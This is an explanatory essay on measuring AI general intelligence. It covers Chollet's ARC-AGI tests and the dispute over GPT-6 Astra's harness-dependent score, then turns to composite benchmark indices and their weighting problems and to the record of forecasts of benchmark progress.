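The other way is to add training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program plays the move stored for the most similar old one. With enough data, the program could play any video game well, but it would be no better prepared for a different game.

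He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it hasn't seen. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

where the system has to reach a fixed level of skill on each task. Suppose, in invented units, that a new game has a difficulty of 6 and that two systems both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge. One plays well after 1 unit of practice and the other after 10. They end up equally skilled, but the first scores 6/3, or 2, and the second 6/12, or 0.5. Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would capture them. No general method can find those lengths, so the formula can guide the design of a test but can't mark one.

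Chollet also doubts that any intelligence is general in an absolute sense, and compares intelligence to physical fitness. Someone who runs well probably also swims and climbs better than average, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at navigating in two dimensions, worse in three and hopeless in four. He concludes that a test of general intelligence should cover the range of things people can learn, and measure machines against people.

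### An ARC puzzle

In 2019 he published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids as examples. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains an incomplete symmetrical pattern and the second contains the finished pattern. The test-taker isn't told about the symmetry and has to work it out from the examples to complete a new grid.

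The format controls for prior knowledge by avoiding words and pictures of real things. The puzzles require only ideas that psychologists think people have at birth or soon after, such as objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The format also limits experience by giving each puzzle its own rule and only a few examples. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not code the answers in advance.

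Guessing is hopeless too, because the test-taker must choose the size of the grid and colour every cell correctly within three tries. There are 10⁹⁰ ways to colour a 9-by-10 grid with ten colours.

Chollet acknowledged weaknesses in ARC. He had no evidence that scores would predict anything outside the test. The puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts, and test-takers couldn't try something and see what happened. He hoped that a program able to solve ARC could learn many useful tasks from a few demonstrations, but said that this might prove as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess.

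### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

For several years, the usual methods solved few of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying vast numbers of combinations of ready-made operations. (Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.) Larger language models trained on more text made little difference. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, puts performance below 20% until 2024, but a timeline from ARC Prize shows two teams at 30% in 2023. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5%, using programs that kept training during the test.

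In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The foundation saw in o3 an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which Chollet's rules allowed. It released a different version of o3 the following April.

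The expensive run suggests that more computing is a third way to raise a score. Chollet's formula counts knowledge and experience but treats computing as an optional extra, so a system can use more of it to gain 12 points without becoming less intelligent by his definition. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle says that o3 is not AGI, asks whether the result showed intelligence in o3 or a weakness in the test, then outlines a new benchmark.

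The ARC Prize Foundation was already developing a successor, ARC-AGI-2, which it released in March 2025. The new test kept the coloured grids but used rules that take several steps to work out. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the older set. The best commercial models scored about 3% in May 2025 and above 90% in July 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best competition entry between those dates scored 24%. It was a small model trained on artificially generated puzzles.

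The foundation accepts that models had become better at reasoning, but believes that developers of the leading models had achieved some of the improvement by training on ARC-style puzzles, by accident or on purpose. A model can write new puzzles in the style of ARC, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful ones. After millions of repetitions, the training puzzles cover so many possibilities that few puzzles in the private set will be truly new. ARC was no longer the kind of test Chollet had wanted, one for which nobody could produce practice material at will.

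The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colours in the usual display of the puzzles. Its training data clearly included ARC material, but the colour references aren't much evidence that it was trained on millions of imitations. Anyone who discusses or draws the public puzzles is likely to use the same colour code, so Gemini could have learned it from ordinary web pages.

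### ARC-AGI-3

With ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games. Chollet had suggested something similar in 2019, with test-takers interacting with a task and being scored on how much feedback they needed. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid and has several levels. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to discover what these actions do and what counts as winning.

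The foundation also kept 110 games private and published only 25, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less. Half of the private games are "semi-private", which means the foundation uses them to test companies' models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks.

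A model earns points for finishing a level in few actions. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions and the model needs *a*, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so a model that finishes the first three at human speed and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions as a person on those levels, it would score only 10%. The percentage therefore doesn't say how many levels a model can finish.

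The foundation had ten people try each game and kept the games that at least two of them finished. That is the basis for its claim that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

At release, no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By April, the foundation had relaxed its human baseline from the second-best of ten players to a more typical player, and its table ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%. The change of leader means little with scores this low.

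### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Six months after that launch, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra and said it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his remarks, which were more tentative than most of the headlines.

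ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model on the semi-private games, 99.9% and 62.7%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test. The foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to condense the conversation when it gets too long.

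OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the message history passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

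The foundation kept its harness simple because a clever one can contain its designers' intelligence. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried these on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to new ones. But it also says that neither of these games was among the three, so the example shows that the harness helped with one unfamiliar game but not the other.

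This argument is also a weak objection to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games. The adapter lets the model remember its recent thinking, as the human testers could. So 99.9% is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do in its normal setup, and 62.7% is the score to compare with those of other companies' models in the standard harness.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Memory alone can't explain the 99.9% either, since Sol with the same two features scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games.

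Memory mattered more to Astra's score than how much the model reasoned. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none". In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at "none" but only 17.5% at "low". This may be because the model did more of its working in the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps, when private reasoning was switched off.

(Live Science describes the adapter as out of reach for rival developers. According to TNW, it uses documented features that any developer can call. Rivals can't use it to run their own models, but they can build an equivalent.)

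### What Astra's result shows

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games, but says it was wrong. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

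That is impressive, but a count of actions covers only part of Chollet's definition. It measures experience inside the game but not what the model learned beforehand. Novel games are supposed to make that earlier learning less useful, but outsiders can't check how many similar games OpenAI used in training. The count also leaves out cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

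ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

Critics could fairly ask whether the foundation had changed its standard for AGI. Semafor had covered the launch of ARC-AGI-3 under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When the foundation previewed the games in 2025, The Decoder quoted it on the gap between people and machines: "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." Taken literally, this means only that a failure rules out AGI, so the foundation has been consistent. But a test that can only rule out AGI can't show that it has arrived. Chollet had also told reporters that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, and the foundation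 does credit Astra with such progress.

Results on other tests help show how much progress this was. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its index of many benchmarks, the same as Sol. Astra did better than Sol on long office projects and made far fewer false statements on a knowledge test. It did worse on customer support, scientific programming and a set of workplace tasks. OpenAI's own figures show gains in most areas.

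The score on ARC-AGI-3, a test meant to measure general intelligence, rose by 55 points while a broad average of other tests stayed flat. The other tests may have failed to detect a real improvement, or ARC-AGI-3 may measure a narrower skill than its makers intended. Comparing two models isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but Chollet said in 2019 that this kind of comparison would be necessary to find out how informative ARC scores are.

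Since Astra's release, Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has claimed a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with the model's official score of 30.16%. If the claim holds for the private games, an older model with better software could already do much of what looked new in Astra. But the figure is the vendor's own, and a near-perfect score on the public games would mean very little, because the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

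### A checklist of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches the range and level of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test scores. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them accurately, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

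The separate scores are more informative than the total. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories, because neither could keep learning from experience as a person does. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still, like someone with amnesia, be unable to store long-term memories. They also say developers can hide this weakness by giving a model a very long record of its recent past. The adapter's condensed record does something similar for Astra, which is enough for a game but might not be enough for a job that lasts a year.

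Critics object that a list of human abilities may not suit machines. Factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ, so psychologists have no reason to list something that nearly every adult can do. But models can fail at such things. Almost anyone running a vending machine would notice that a delivery hadn't come, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

Abilities may also group differently in models than in people. When Desai and colleagues compared models' scores, the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" barely separated the benchmarks. The equal weights are also a convention, with no basis in the psychology for counting speed as much as reasoning.

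These are good objections to treating the list as complete or the total as precise, but weaker objections to using human abilities at all. AGI usually means a machine that can do what people can, so a list of what people can do is a sensible place to start, and Chollet defends measuring machines against humans on similar grounds. He would object that developers who know the list can build or train for each ability separately. A long and varied list makes this more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

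### The need for new tests

Under Chollet's definition, a puzzle measures learning only the first time someone tries it, so testing requires a supply of new puzzles. In 2019 he suggested a program that would keep generating new tasks, drawing on the real world for variety. New puzzles in a single format would be enough if that format captured general intelligence, but the foundation has changed what it tests with each version. It now describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new versions, and it is considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI systems that improve themselves. The foundation has become good at finding what current models lack, which is useful, but tests designed around those weaknesses get replaced as models improve, just as other benchmarks do.

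The list of abilities avoids part of this problem because its ten headings can stay the same, although the questions under them leak and saturate like any others and have to be replaced. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore describe the kinds of task an examiner should set and let the examiner use the best tests available at the time. A model's score could then change because somebody had written a better test.

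Both approaches miss some gaps in ability. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick writes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He had it write an original research paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. The idea was clever and the data suited it, but the paper ran to 182 pages because the model added another analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Knowing what to leave out is not one of the ten abilities, and a player can win every ARC game without it.

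## Does combining many tasks into one score give a better measure?

Hendrycks and colleagues combined their ten ability scores into a single percentage by weighting them equally. Other organizations similarly combine scores from many existing benchmarks and publish the result as a composite index. This seems to help with the narrowness of individual tests, because a model that can only do algebra will not get a high average across algebra, programming and essay writing. But someone has to choose the benchmarks and their weights, and those choices can change which model ranks first.

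### How averaging can reverse a ranking

Suppose three models take tests in mathematics, coding and writing, and get these invented scores (in percent).

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Average without writing | Average of all three | Average with mathematics counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 75 | 66.7 | 72.5 |
| B | 70 | 76 | 70 | 73 | 72 | 71.5 |
| C | 64 | 80 | 75 | 72 | 73 | 70.8 |

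When the average covers only mathematics and coding, the models rank A, B, C. Adding writing reverses the order to C, B, A, and then counting mathematics twice restores the original order. The models' scores on each task are the same in all three cases, and any of the three averages would be easy to defend.

The order can change only because A is ahead on one test and behind on the others. If A had scored highest on all three tests, no choice of weights could have put it below B or C. Benchmarks mostly agree on how to rank models that differ widely in strength, so the choice of tests matters most for ranking the few best models.

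Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, measured how much real rankings depend on the choice of tasks. They took the scores of more than 55 models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and ranked the models by their average score on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another in their top three models.

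Only six of the 55 models were winners. Many of the models were also minor variants of one design, so their scores were probably close enough for chance to decide some of the places. Dehghani and colleagues found larger differences in VTAB, a set of 19 vision tasks that range from recognizing breeds of pet to detecting cancer in tissue samples. On average, ranking 32 models by a single task put only about 80% of pairs in the same order as the full score did, and on some tasks more pairs were reversed than kept.

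Equal weights don't give tests equal influence either, because a test on which scores vary widely moves the average more. Researchers test game-playing programs on a set of Atari video games, and on a few of them, such as Atlantis, the programs score orders of magnitude higher than a person. Those few games dominate the mean, so many researchers now report the median instead. But Dehghani and colleagues found that the mean and the median rank the programs differently, and that using only one loses information.

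### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

A benchmark can stop a single test from dominating by ignoring the size of the scores and using only the rankings. HELM does this by counting how often each model beats the others across all the tasks. But Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that with this method, adding another model can change the order of the existing ones.

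Their example has three models and nine tasks. On four tasks the order is A, B, C, on three it is B, C, A, and on two it is C, A, B. Each model gets one point for every opponent it beats on each task, so A and B have ten points each and C has seven. Now add a fourth model, D, which ranks directly below B on every task. B beats D nine times, A beats it six times and C twice, so the totals are now 19 for B, 16 for A and 9 for C. (The paper gives A 17, but the rankings it lists add up to 16.) B now leads, although the order of A, B and C hasn't changed on any task.

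Better counting can't remove this kind of problem completely. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about elections, which Zhang and Hardt apply to benchmarks by treating the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. With three or more models, no method that uses only rankings can do all of the following:

- handle every possible combination of rankings;
- put one model above another whenever every task does;
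- prevent any single task from always deciding the result;
- order any two models by looking only at how the tasks rank those two.

HELM's method breaks the last condition.

The theorem doesn't cover averages of the scores themselves, so Zhang and Hardt tested those by experiment. They calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct answers in a task. Replacing 40% of the answers shrinks every model's lead over its rivals on that task by 40%. This noise doesn't change the models' order on the task, but it makes the task count for less in the average, just as lowering its weight would. For each of seven benchmarks, they used an algorithm to search for the amounts of noise that would change the final ranking most.

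The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change. The correlation between these differences and the share of pairs of models that switched places was 0.96. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank models alike, 12% of pairs switched. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks range from common sense to mathematics, 54% of pairs switched, and one model moved about 85 places in a list of 100. For eleven rank-based benchmarks, where the algorithm added weaker models instead of noise, the correlation was 0.61.

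The more varied an index's tasks are, the more its ranking depends on how they are weighted. This is awkward for anyone who wants a general index, but it is almost inevitable, because if every task ranks the models identically, no weights can change the order. The numbers also describe a worst case, since the algorithm could remove about 99% of a task's correct answers, which no one designing an index would do. When the algorithm had to keep at least half of the correct answers, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still switched. That figure is more realistic and still large enough to matter to a developer near the top.

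The difficulty is worse when an index mixes capability with efficiency. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared models on accuracy, speed and length of output in each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so each model lost to one of the others on most measures. They found a cycle like this among the models in 51 of the 57 subjects.

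But Gordienko and colleagues also describe conditions under which circles can't form. Under one, the models can be arranged along a line so that, on each measure, one model ranks highest and the others rank lower the further they are from it in either direction. If the line runs from small models to large ones, for example, a small model might rank highest on speed and a large one on accuracy. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tested, or 41%. The makers of an index can therefore check whether a sensible overall ranking exists.

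### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A plain average also requires every model to have taken every test, and few have. Developers stop running old benchmarks once their models score near the maximum, and old models would score close to zero on the new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains the method, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed together.

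Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This gives 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it approaches 100% or 0% as capability rises far above difficulty or falls far below it. With a large slope, scores climb quickly as capability increases, so the benchmark separates models well over a narrow range and then saturates. The paper estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, they would score 31% and 79%.

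The formula lets researchers compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 1 unit below the hard one's difficulty. The hard benchmark must therefore be 3 units harder than the easy one. A new model that scores 73% on the hard benchmark is 1 unit above its difficulty, and so 4 units above the old model.

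In practice the slopes are unknown too, and one linking model could be unusual, so the method needs a lot of overlap. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. They adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

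These scores don't determine where zero is or how big a unit is. For example, adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. The index includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI recalculates everything when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

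The method assumes that a single number can describe a model, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions accounted for 71% of the variation on average.

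The results also held up when Ho and colleagues changed details of the model. Choosing a different benchmark as the fixed point made little difference to the estimates, and a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data about as well as the curve. They also refitted the model 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random each time. The median estimate of yearly progress was 0.54 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set.

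So the index doesn't depend on just a few benchmarks. But every random selection came from the same 38, which probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as the researchers say, and leaving some out at random can't reveal a bias that the rest share. The choice of benchmarks also works as a hidden weighting. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, although the questions would be the same. Fields where researchers keep publishing new benchmarks will therefore count for more in the index, whether or not they matter more to general capability.

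### Testing for gaming

If developers train their models for particular benchmarks, an index that contains those benchmarks will overstate what the models can do. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues divided benchmarks from 2024 onwards into two groups: nine on which at least one of eight leading developers had published a result, and ten on which none had. They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group.

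Models looked more capable on the benchmarks that developers publish, but only by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress at the paper's rate. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random many times. Between 10% and 37% of the random divisions gave a gap at least as large, depending on which benchmark served as the fixed point. The test found no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

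The comparison could easily have missed some gaming. With only 19 benchmarks, a moderate effect is hard to distinguish from luck, and the gap was in the direction that gaming would produce. Publishing a score is also a poor sign that a developer trained for the test. A developer might practise on every benchmark it can find and publish results on half of them, or train on exam-style questions in general. Either would raise scores on benchmarks with and without published results, leaving no gap to detect.

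An average over all models would also hide gaming by a few of them. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the leading commercial ones than they are.

### Reliability and validity

A composite index makes measurement more precise, but people can easily mistake that precision for validity. Psychologists call a measure reliable if repeating it with other tests of the same kind would give nearly the same result. A reliable measure isn't necessarily valid, because it may consistently measure something other than what it was meant to measure.

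Averaging clearly improves reliability. Suppose *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, and each has a variance of 1. Part of that variance, *r*, comes from whatever the tests have in common, and the remaining 1 − *r* is peculiar to each test. In an average, the common part stays at *r*, but the peculiar parts tend to cancel out and shrink to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The common part's share of the total is then *r*/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which simplifies to

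*kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. The median correlation in Epoch AI's comparison of benchmarks is 0.73. At that correlation, reliability is 0.73 for one test, 0.93 for five and 0.98 for seventeen, so the last twelve tests add only 0.05.

The models in that comparison differ enormously in strength, so those reliabilities are too high for models of similar strength. If the correlation between tests among this year's leading models were 0.3, five tests would have a combined reliability of 0.68 and seventeen would have 0.88. Extra tests would then be well worth running, at least for ranking those models on the kinds of task the tests contain.

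The formula counts everything the tests have in common as the thing we want to measure. If all seventeen tests consist of clear questions with known answers, then skill at answering such questions is part of what they share, and averaging preserves it. Similarly, averaging seventeen written driving exams would give a very precise score, but that score would be a poor measure of how well someone can park.

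Suppose an ability the benchmarks don't test, such as running a project for a year, correlates at 0.5 with whatever the benchmarks have in common and is unrelated to everything else they measure. The average of five benchmarks would correlate with that ability at 0.48 and the average of seventeen at 0.49, and adding more similar benchmarks could not raise the correlation above 0.5.

Adding a different kind of test would help more. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' assessment, and no average of hour-long tests would have revealed this. But a test of something new is likely to correlate weakly with the others, so including it makes the ranking depend more on how much weight the test is given. The Epoch method may also give such a test little influence, because a benchmark whose scores don't follow overall capability gets a shallow slope,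 and benchmarks with shallower slopes affect the estimates less.

### An index with changing contents

Benchmarks saturate inside an index too, so its makers have to keep replacing them. Artificial Analysis maintains the Intelligence Index, a weighted average, and has revised it repeatedly in 2026. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0 as an average of ten benchmarks and gives GPT-5.2 the highest index score, 51. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed one and shifted the weights towards agentic tasks. On 4 September, it dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, added one test of office work and one on long documents, and gave more weight to tests with private questions. It released version 4.3 within days.

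GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index and 53 on version 4.3, where it tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1. The index had changed, and Astra hadn't become worse. In an equal average of ten tests, replacing one on which a model scores 90% with one on which it scores 30% lowers the total by 6 points. Scores from different versions therefore can't be meaningfully compared. For example, GPT-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.0 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47 on version 4.3, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.2 is the better model.

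The revisions also changed the gap between models. Astra and Sol had tied at 61, which made Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 look inconsistent with its other results. On version 4.3, Astra leads by 6 points. The new tests may be better at detecting a real improvement, or they may happen to suit Astra, and the index alone can't show which. Either way, the earlier tie was weaker evidence against a general improvement than it seemed.

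The company has sensible reasons for the changes, since it wants tasks that are closer to real work and private questions that are harder to game. But with a plain average, changing the tests also changes the scale. Epoch's method handles this better because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so adding a hard one doesn't automatically lower every model's score.

### Several scores instead of one

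Another response is to publish more than one number. Epoch AI has separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and Artificial Analysis has them for work such as using tools and handling long documents. A company that knows what it wants a model for will find these more useful than a general index. But they are less precise, since a domain index can rest on very few results (Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks).

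In those indices, people decide in advance which benchmarks belong together. An unofficial extension of Epoch's index is designed to infer the groups from the scores. It gives each model four abilities instead of one, and each benchmark four weights that determine how much each ability helps. The model's expected score depends on the weighted sum of its abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

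The extension also includes people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, and their results are the main reason for having several scales. Average people score almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and no better than chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale cannot rank people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

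The benchmarks fell into four groups: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Estimates from late August 2026 put the best models ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and about level with skilled non-specialists on agentic work. On the puzzles, the models had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The version with four abilities was also much better than a version with one at predicting scores the researchers had withheld.

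Its comparisons with humans need careful interpretation, though. Skilled non-specialists scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below chance, while the best model scored 94.6%. That scale seems to measure recall of facts from many sciences at least as much as the ability to do science, so a higher score doesn't mean a model is a better scientist than a committee of experts.

The four groups also depend on the researchers' assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and when the researchers fitted the statistical model to those alone, different runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed on the groups only after the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything, and that each new AI model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on agentic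 work. Nobody had tested the leading AI models on the older question-answering tests, so those models' positions on that scale came from the assumptions.

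## How well can benchmark scores themselves be forecast?

Statistical models like that one can estimate a score missing from a table. Predicting the best score on some future date is harder, because the forecaster also has to guess what developers will have built by then. People have published such forecasts since at least 2021, and their accuracy is easy to check. The forecasts have erred in both directions, but in most of the large misses, scores rose faster than forecasters expected.

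### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June in each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. On MATH, a benchmark of contest problems, the best score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 68%.

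The forecasters had also given ranges, and both results fell in the far tails, so their forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was too fast. He also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's 2026 forecast.

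Some of this was bad luck. The record on MATH came from Google's Minerva model, whose results came out on the day the question closed. If they had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked much better. The best score on a given date often depends on one release. Some of the benchmark records that Ott and colleagues collected barely moved for years and then jumped.

The forecasters somewhat overestimated progress on one of the four benchmarks, adversarial CIFAR-10, predicting a score of 70.4%. This benchmark tests whether programs can recognize objects in small photographs altered to mislead them.

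Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, which were much better. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that MATH reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th. Forecasters on the website Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining two published methods would give 74.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Two good forecasts are too few to prove much skill, but Steinhardt had also published his reasons in advance, and most of the improvements he listed did happen.

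### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest asked the public to predict several benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The 421 people who took part were an unusual group, since half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
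|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and claimed scores of about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, so many forecasters started from higher scores than the table shows. Even so, their record is far better than Hypermind's in 2022.

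Forecasters who explained their high estimates for SWE-bench Verified said that developers train specifically for it and that scores climb quickly once a benchmark reaches the middle of its curve. Both points were reasonable, but the ceiling was probably lower than they thought. OpenAI's later audit implies that a model could legitimately score only about 84%. Before that audit, Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were limiting scores. It estimated that 5% to 10% of the questions were faulty and noted that 87% had been solved by at least one model. But a model can pass a faulty question by luck or from memory, so the 87% doesn't show that the ceiling was above 84%.

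By contrast, many forecasters expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but developers did publish them.

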